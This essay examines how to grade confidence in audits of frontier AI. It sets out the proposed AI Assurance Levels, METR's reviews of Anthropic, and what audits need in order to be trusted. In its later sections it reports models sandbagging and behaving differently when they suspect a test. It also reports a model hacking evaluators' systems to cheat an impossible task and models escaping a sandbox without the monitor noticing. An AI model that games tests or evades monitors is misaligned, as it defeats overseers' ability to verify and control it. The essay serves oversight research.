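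Reasonable and limited assurance differ in how much "engagement risk" they allow, which is the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion about a claim that is materially false. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) requires auditors to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level for reasonable assurance. The risk may be higher for limited assurance, but the work must still increase readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

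Suppose a company reports that it investigated 98% of last year's 2,000 serious complaints within a week. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the staff, read through the complaints log and ask about any month that looks odd. If something suggests that the figure may be materially wrong, the auditor has to keep investigating until they resolve the doubt.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor also has to understand the controls behind the figure, such as who can close a complaint, and confirm that the company uses them. If the auditor plans to rely on those controls, the auditor has to test them too. The auditor might also trace 200 complaints back to the original emails, and search the emails for complaints that never reached the log.

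Readers can tell from the wording of the conclusion which kind of work the auditor did. According to ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, an auditor giving reasonable assurance uses a positive form, an opinion that the figure is fairly stated. An auditor giving limited assurance uses a negative form, reporting that nothing came to light to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. A careless reader can mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance, but an auditor who did less work is less likely to have found a problem.

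The IAASB notes that the level of assurance is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification" and depends on professional judgement. Limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial to slightly less than reasonable assurance, so the report has to summarise what the auditor did. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

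This makes the scale flexible enough to cover almost any subject, but two limited-assurance reports become hard to compare, because one auditor may have spent three days on the complaints and another three weeks. Most countries that are making assurance of sustainability reports mandatory are starting with limited assurance and plan to move to reasonable assurance later. This gives companies time to improve their records, but readers need to check which level a report provides.

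### What the schemes take for granted

All four schemes require a statement of what counts as success. Under IEC 61508, engineers must fully determine the safety requirements before they design the safety system. An auditor needs criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The IAASB states that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, in which the auditor does less work.

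Assurance also depends on the specification being right. In two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The software did what its specification required. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would react quickly and correctly. Testing the code more thoroughly against that specification would not have corrected the assumption.

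A hazard analysis can also assign levels only to dangers that somebody thought of. Engineers can't test everything a complex system might do, so they rely on experience with similar machines, past accidents and the machine's physical limits. For example, a blade under a cover can injure an operator in fairly few ways. Even so, Redmill warns that analysts tend to overlook hazards from the safety system itself. A fire-protection system, for instance, could kill people by wrongly releasing a smothering gas into an occupied room.

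Finally, the evidence applies only to one product in one setting. The first Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed less than a minute after launch in 1996, partly because its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4 nearly unchanged. The software had worked well on the older rocket, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and a number in the program became too large for the space reserved for it.

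Aircraft makers can control each change to an aircraft and repeat the relevant checks, which is practical when changes are infrequent. AI systems change much faster. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers, warns that an accurate audit conclusion could become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

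## What levels of assurance have been proposed for AI?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for grading audits of leading AI companies. Its 48 authors work at research institutes, universities, testing organisations and a few companies. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company, for longer, and take less of what it tells them on trust. An AAL does not grade safety, so auditors working at a high level could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

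By December 2026, outside evaluators had done work that resembled AAL-1 and parts of AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 seemed to depend on methods that researchers were still developing.

### Why auditors would examine the whole company

The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. For each risk, the auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

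A finding can be true of one model and still give a false picture of the company that made it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an "abstraction error" and describes four ways to make one:

- Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible system and missing a riskier one. A company's public chatbot may refuse to write malware, while a version for selected customers has weaker filters.
- Configuration drift means that the system changes after the audit. An auditor might test a chatbot in March, and in April the company might let the same model run commands on other computers. The model is the same, but it can now do much more damage.
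- Safe parts can also make an unsafe whole. A model might answer ten harmless-looking requests in ten separate chats, and an attacker could combine the answers into a working attack. The error can run the other way too, because strong controls can keep the risk from a dangerous model low.
- A boundary mismatch occurs when a company protects its public service well and its internal computers badly. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the filters that the auditor tested.

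To avoid these errors, a lead auditor would combine evidence about the company's AI systems, computing hardware and governance. Hardware records can reveal a large unannounced training run, because the run occupies chips that an auditor can count. Evidence about governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence, for example by showing who wrote a risk assessment and whether that person's bonus depended on an early release.

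Auditing a whole company is much more work than testing a model, and the paper acknowledges that it is hard to do in practice. A bank that wants a chatbot to draft letters may reasonably care only about that chatbot. The paper allows narrow audits, provided that the auditors explain how the part they examined relates to the rest of the company.

### The four levels

The table gives the main features of each level and the paper's January 2026 estimates of costs and dates. An API is the interface through which customers' programs use a model, and a model's weights are the numbers it learns in training.

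| Level | Length | What the auditors can see | Who audits | Cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some inner workings of the key systems; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | One or more accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
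| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, training data and relevant internal messages | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the chips and buildings, with unannounced inspections | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

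The cost figures are rough estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. The rules on auditor independence become stricter at each level.

A developer that releases four major models a year and pays for an AAL-1 audit of each would spend $1.2–2.4 million, possibly more than one AAL-2 audit of the company would cost. Automation could lower costs, although auditors may spend the savings on more thorough tests as models become more dangerous.

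The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might be companies that have produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best available. The paper does not settle when a company should need AAL-3 or AAL-4.

### One claim at each level

A company might claim that its models don't give customers reliable help with novel cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) points out that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, so for a leading developer this claim would now depend mostly on safeguards.

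For AAL-1, auditors might spend three weeks running their own hacking tests through the API, trying to get past the filters, and interviewing a few key staff. If they make 300 attempts with the filters on and none produces a working attack, they can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time (3/300). But criminals may try other kinds of attempt, and they have more than three weeks. The auditors could report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that this system reliably helps criminals, but they could say little about the company's other models.

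An AAL-1 audit can find basic safeguard failures, obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal. It is likely to miss abilities that only a very skilled tester could bring out. It will also miss problems that the company hides, because the auditors largely accept what its staff tell them.

At AAL-2, the auditors switch off every safeguard to see what the models can do, and check for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. They compare statistical patterns in the outputs to confirm that customers are using the model the auditors tested. They also read the records of the decision to release the model and rerun a sample of the company's own tests.

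If the company ran 40 hacking tests and misreported the results of four, an auditor who reruns eight at random has a 39% chance of missing all four. The auditors could honestly conclude that the company followed its release rules for this model, and that its claim held up in the systems and records they sampled. This level can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a secret model or a well-organised fraud.

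At AAL-3, the auditors can examine anything, watch major training runs and releases as they happen, and account for how the company uses its computing power. A company with 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If reliable records account for all but 1 million of them, the company can't have hidden a 5-million-chip-hour training run that month. It could still have hidden a 20,000-chip-hour run that stripped the safeguards from an existing model.

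The auditors could then conclude that the claim very probably holds for all the company's models, and that there was no secret training run above an agreed size. They would still be assuming that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment or the chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will try to cheat, such as a rival government checking compliance with an AI agreement. The chips would produce cryptographic records of what they had run, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Independent teams would repeat one another's checks, and employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power. The auditors could conclude that the claim holds even if the company had tried to deceive them. They could still be wrong if someone had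 invented a completely new way to evade the checks.

None of the levels defines "reliable" or "novel". A company could call help reliable only if it works nine times in ten, and an AAL-4 audit could then confirm that a model that succeeds eight times in ten does not give reliable help. The Common Criteria have the same weakness, since a product can get a high grade for a modest claim.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

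METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has published some of the work that is easiest to compare with the AALs. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that two of Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of sabotage (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)). *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this review among the first AAL-1 audits, but the classification was not independent because three of the paper's authors were from METR.

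A later review shows that outsiders can find flaws in a developer's evidence without a long investigation. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, and thought the report itself did not adequately support its conclusion.

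Access has varied a lot between reviews. In March 2026, METR (2026) used an unredacted copy of a sabotage report and other materials. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. The October review seems to fall below AAL-1, which includes testing the system itself.

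METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much further, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

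METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up at the time.

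In length and access to internal records, the assessment resembles AAL-2. It falls short in other ways:

- Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. AAL-2 auditors test the key systems and rerun some of the company's evaluations.
- Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. AAL-2 auditors would normally see records of how a company allocates computing power.
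- The work took about 27 person-weeks. At the estimated minimum price of an AAL-2 audit, each person-week would cost more than $36,000, so the paper probably had a larger project in mind.

The assessment also covered only one question, the pace of research, and not whether safeguards work. On that question, it could reasonably count as AAL-2 in some respects and AAL-1 in others. METR calls it "high-access", which is not one of the four levels. A single grade doesn't show such differences, as Redmill found with safety integrity levels, and buyers would learn more from a short list of what the auditors did.

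### What readers could not see

METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

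The AALs don't deal well with this situation. An AAL describes what the auditors examined, so METR's staff and a member of the public would see the same grade, even though the public has much weaker grounds for believing the conclusion. It would help to have a separate grade for how much of the evidence readers can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests another partial answer, publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

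Even with redactions, the access gave outsiders new information. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but still less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a possibility that someone reading only the public report could easily have missed.

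### Were the forecasts right?

The forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid-2026 looks slightly optimistic. METR's assessment started on 12 August and met only part of the description of AAL-2. The forecast was also conditional on standard methods and better protection for companies' secrets.

Anthropic has since given evaluators deeper access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Future assessments under these terms could come closer to AAL-2, especially if the evaluators test unreleased models themselves.

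Deeper access makes evaluators more attractive targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A developer would still want to see strong security before sharing unreleased models or detailed safety documents with any evaluator.

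AAL-3 now looks unlikely by early 2027, because it would require continuous monitoring and the authority to examine anything in the company, while METR's November assessment still let Anthropic decline requests. Reaching AAL-4 by late 2027 would require even more new technology. More than 100 researchers working on that technology met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could verify facts about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights or computers (*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026)). They covered zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, and sensors that measure what hardware is doing.

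Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the paper's first author, announced the institute behind the AALs, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. It is unclear whether AVERI or anyone else has completed an audit that formally carries an AAL.

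Laws could create more demand for such audits. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets developers design their own ways of managing risk and gives government bodies a role in verifying the developers' claims. Ziosi and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that the state still needed to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

### Other ways to grade AI

Most other graded schemes for AI grade risk, as the EU's AI Act does with its "high-risk" category. Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy had "AI Safety Levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Despite the similar name, an AI Safety Level does not indicate how thoroughly an outsider checked those safeguards.

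Insurers measure risk in money. Suppose an insurer thinks a business that uses a certain model has a 1% chance each year of a $50 million loss, an expected loss of $500,000. If an audit of the model lowers the insurer's estimate of that chance to 0.6%, the expected loss falls to $300,000. The $200,000 saving would not cover even the cheapest AAL-1 audit, but 100 such businesses would save $20 million. This is a good reason to audit the model's developer once instead of having every customer commission its own audit.

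The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard for deciding whom to insure, and *Frontier AI Auditing* cites it as an example of how insurers could reward audited businesses. The company also has an interest in the AALs. It is one of AVERI's funders, according to The Decoder, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper.

The ISO/IEC report TR 5469 grades AI used in the safety functions of machines by how far established engineering methods apply to it. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would close the gap. Class III covers AI for which no known methods would close the gap. The classes describe how much rigour is available, not how much a particular company applied. A general-purpose model would probably belong in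 Class III for most safety functions.

The UK government's 2025 plan for the assurance market deals with the quality of the people and firms that check AI systems, but doesn't grade the systems or the confidence that a particular check deserves. Singapore's AI Verify gives companies a framework and software for testing their systems against a set of principles, and produces a report. It doesn't grade risk, rigour or confidence, so a buyer still has to work out what the results mean.

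The AALs therefore seem to fill a gap, because they grade confidence in a conclusion and tie that grade to the rigour of the audit. The name could still cause confusion, because an earlier work used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning. This overlap came to light only after most of the paper had been written. A buyer who sees an "AAL-2" label should check which scheme it refers to.

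### Objections to the levels and to audits inside companies

Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that the basic structure for assurance is already in place and the field now needs the right content. The AALs are open to this criticism because they specify how deeply to look, but not which hacking tests to run or what result is good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that audits need meaningful safety standards to check companies against. I think audits need both these standards and a test method, but a test method would probably be more useful now, since two AAL-2 audits with different tests would be hard to compare.

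Other critics worry about placing auditors inside AI companies. They were responding to a September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, not to the AALs, but their objections also apply to the higher levels. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects auditors to befriend the staff and become reluctant to criticise them.

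This is a serious problem for AAL-3, under which a lead auditor might work with one company for years. The paper proposes to limit it with several auditors, an oversight body that can inspect their work, and waiting periods before people move between a company and its auditor. But auditors also learn what documents leave out through close contact, and Chiodo himself says they primarily need access to people. The risk already exists in practice. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

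Chiodo also objects to letting the company redact reports. Amodei answered that Anthropic could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. METR's November publications partly support this, since they included criticism of Anthropic's own risk report. However, according to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

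Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. That would be very expensive if taken literally. But two or three auditors clearly can't examine every part of a frontier developer, and the four levels don't include a required number of auditors.

The models may cause the hardest problem. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models were more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs, Krywko reports, although the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer did.

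An honest company could therefore pass an audit because its model behaved better for the auditors than it does for customers. Most of the extra checks at AAL-4 would not catch this, because they look for deception by the company. AAL-2 includes tests for sandbagging, but those tests may stop working as models improve. Chiodo suggests observing models in ordinary use, without cues that they are being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that this would not reveal new problems before they happen, and says the field doesn't really know how to solve the sandbagging problem.

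## What would a level of assurance for AI need in order to be trusted?

A grade such as AAL-2 is useful only if people outside the audit have good reason to believe it. That requires a precise claim, valid evidence, an argument connecting the two, competent and independent auditors with enough access, rules for when the result expires, and penalties for a false or careless audit. By December 2026, auditors' access had improved the most. The biggest gaps were in penalties and in evidence about how models behave when nobody is testing them.

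### 1. A precise claim

Auditors can only check a claim that could turn out to be false. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that what AI companies say about losing control of AI is "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but wrote this in a personal capacity.

A usable claim about a chatbot might be: "From January to March 2027, version 4.1, with its filters on, will give dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations about medicines." This includes the version, settings, period and limit, but it still needs a criterion for "dangerous". The company could count an answer as dangerous if at least two of three pharmacists, working separately, think following it could put a patient in hospital.

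*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria and suggests that they register them before seeing any results. Otherwise a company can choose whichever measure makes it look best. Suppose a new filter has no effect, and the company compares chatbots with and without it on 20 unrelated measures. If each measure has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95²⁰).

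In January 2026 the same paper found no universally accepted set of criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. Auditors can write their own precise claims about tasks with a clear outcome, such as breaking into a test network. A claim like "this model will not undermine human control" is much harder to make precise, because people disagree about what would count as undermining it.

### 2. Valid evidence

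Suppose auditors hold 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot and find no dangerous answers. By the 3/*n* rule from aircraft and factory safety, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the chatbot has a million such conversations a day, it could still give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

The auditors would need 3 million clean tests to support a limit of one dangerous answer a day. At a minute each, reading the answers would take a pharmacist 25 years of full-time work. Another AI model could read them instead, but the auditors would then have to measure how often it misses a dangerous answer.

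The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Testers can roughly achieve this for ordinary patients, but attackers choose their inputs. Suppose a strange phrase switches off the chatbot's caution, and ordinary users type it once in 10 million conversations. The 3,000 tests have about a 0.03% chance of including it. If somebody posts the phrase online, every attacker can use it the same day, and the failure rate among attackers could approach 100%. For deliberate misuse, a more informative report would state how many skilled people tried to defeat the safeguards, for how long and with which tools.

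The calculation also fails if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

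In the worst case, a model would never misbehave when it suspected a test. If the chatbot suspected a test in 96% of the 3,000 conversations, only the other 120 would be evidence of how it behaves in real use. The auditors could then claim only that the failure rate was below 2.5% (3/120), which would allow up to 25,000 dangerous answers a day.

The true effect is probably smaller, since a model can consider the possibility of a test and still act as it otherwise would. But nobody seems to know how much smaller. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's analysis of the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving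 little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

Auditors can't solve the problem of models recognizing tests by discarding the runs in which a model mentions one, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

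Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the July test in which that model attacked a real software project. In replications, the model often gave invalid justifications for believing that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly decides during a test that it is in a simulation could make the same mistake in real use.

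Test scores can also be wrong because a model cheats. AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration error made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A less careful tester might record a successful cheat as a solved task. AISI now uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, but treats the number of cases it finds as a lower bound.

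Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can partly address this problem by trying to suppress the model's awareness of a test and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, says this kind of steering was used in testing an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. But there is no agreed rule for how much to reduce confidence in a clean result when the model may have known it was being tested.

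### 3. An argument from the evidence to the claim

Engineers in other industries often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A short safety case for an AI agent that writes software at a bank might look like this.

Claim: until 30 June, the agent will not cause lasting damage to customers' payment records.

1. The agent has no way to log in to the payment system. *Evidence:* security testers searched everything the agent can read for two weeks and found no working password.
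2. If the agent tries to break in, a monitor will stop it. *Evidence:* testers told the agent to try 200 times, and the monitor stopped 194 of the attempts.
3. If the agent does change any records, the bank can restore them within an hour. *Evidence:* the bank has done this successfully in four drills, using backups that the agent cannot reach.

A critic can see from the argument which steps to check. The monitor missed 3% of the attempts, so the claim depends heavily on the other two steps. Step 3 would fail if a change went unnoticed for months, because the backups would then contain the same error. The bank needs evidence that it would notice such a change in time.

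Recent AISI results would be a reason to examine step 2 closely. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In one experiment, the institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape.

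AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But if the bank tested its monitor on last year's model and then upgraded the agent, the 194 successes would provide little evidence about the new agent.

Developers' risk reports are probably the closest things to public safety cases for frontier models. Outside criticism can improve them. METR reviewed the part about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, then published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the report.

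Cotra doubts that auditors should start from safety cases, because the science of AI loss of control is too immature. On this view, outside investigators should form hypotheses about what could go wrong and look for evidence, as scientists do. This seems right for a general claim about loss of control, since a safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of. The bank's task is easier, because it knows which records it wants to protect and who can change them.

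### 4. Access that also protects secrets

Auditors need information that could help a competitor or a criminal. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting it with methods taken mostly from other industries. Before a merger, for example, companies often let a "clean team" study confidential files in a closed-off data room, and keep its members out of decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest.

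One technical option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The company loads its model's weights, the auditor loads the test questions, and only the scores come out, so neither sees what the other loaded. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but when the paper appeared, it had used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

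Auditors also need to protect their test questions, in case a developer trains a model on them. They can plant a unique string of text among the questions and check later whether a model can reproduce it. This could reveal a leak, but the auditors would still have to write new questions.

Evaluators have had much better access in 2026 than before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. To protect such information, METR (2026) sorts it into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename.

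The right to publish has also become stronger. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' October review of its risk report. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of METR's embedded team, under terms announced the same month.

However, this access depends on voluntary agreements with companies. If a company refuses to show its records of computing use, an evaluator working under such an agreement can only report the refusal. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors assume the worst when a company withholds information without a good reason. A financial auditor does something similar by refusing to give a clean opinion, which puts pressure on the company because investors and regulators expect one.

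### 5. Competent and independent auditors

An accreditation scheme would let a buyer who can't judge an auditor's work check the auditor's qualifications instead. ISO/IEC 42006 covers firms that certify management systems, but an auditor can meet it without knowing how to test a model for sandbagging. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a programme with a basic qualification for all auditors and specialist endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. University researchers could take extra training and work on audits part-time, which would ease the shortage of experts. The programme still seemed to be a proposal in late 2026.

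Independence may be harder to ensure than competence. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR goes further and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, although it does use a lot of free model access.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is not enough. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard. But a strict rule would also exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models. As a compromise, *Frontier AI Auditing*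 suggests that people who recently left a developer could do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit.

Evidence from pollution audits suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own auditors to measure their emissions. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements.

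Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. The behaviour of an AI model is also much harder to measure than smoke, so a second auditor of a model would find it harder to prove that the first had been too lenient.

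An AI version could charge every frontier developer a fee and let an independent body choose the auditors. This would also keep auditors from depending too heavily on any one developer for their fees. Accounting rules often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client who provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be many more frontier developers than that. *Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress on alternative ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026. Donations have worked for METR, but they may not cover regular audits of every frontier developer at $1 million or more each.

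Someone also has to check the auditors. The paper's model for this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other work.

The proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a private nonprofit, so that it could pay more than a government agency does, but a government would approve its standards. It could repeat an audit with the same access and compare the results. It could also fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Several governments could appoint board members to prevent any one of them from controlling it.

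The PCAOB's record suggests that such a body would find many problems but not eliminate them. Its staff found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The staff pick many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But the PCAOB had existed for two decades by then, and financial auditing, unlike AI auditing, has settled rules and a large supply of trained practitioners.

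### 6. Rules for when a result expires

METR published its review of Anthropic's August report on 5 November. The review covered the models that existed on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, but a reader in November wanted to know about the current models.

The risks from small changes can also add up. Suppose a company updates its chatbot 50 times a year, and each update has a 2% chance of breaking a safeguard. After six months, or 25 updates, there is about a 40% chance that at least one update has broken a safeguard (1 − 0.98²⁵).

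*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each result should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If one of them changes significantly, the result would lapse or drop to a lower level until auditors had looked again. The paper matches the frequency of checks to the speed of change:

- Auditors would examine a company's governance and security once or twice a year.
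- A new model, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review.
- Software would watch continuously for changes in the filters or in the model's behaviour.

It is hard to decide which changes count as significant. If an audit lapsed after every update, companies would pay for constant re-audits or stop fixing small problems. If it lapsed only after a new model release, a company could let an audited chatbot run commands on customers' computers and keep its grade. An accountant can ask whether an error is large enough to mislead an investor, but according to the paper, there is no consensus yet on an equivalent test for AI.

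A result can also become outdated even if the company changes nothing. Someone might publish a new method for getting past safety filters, or write software that lets an old model carry out longer attacks. The list of conditions should therefore include assumptions about the outside world, such as "no publicly known method defeats the filter". A fixed expiry date is also sensible, because nobody can list every relevant change in advance.

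### 7. Consequences for a false or failed audit

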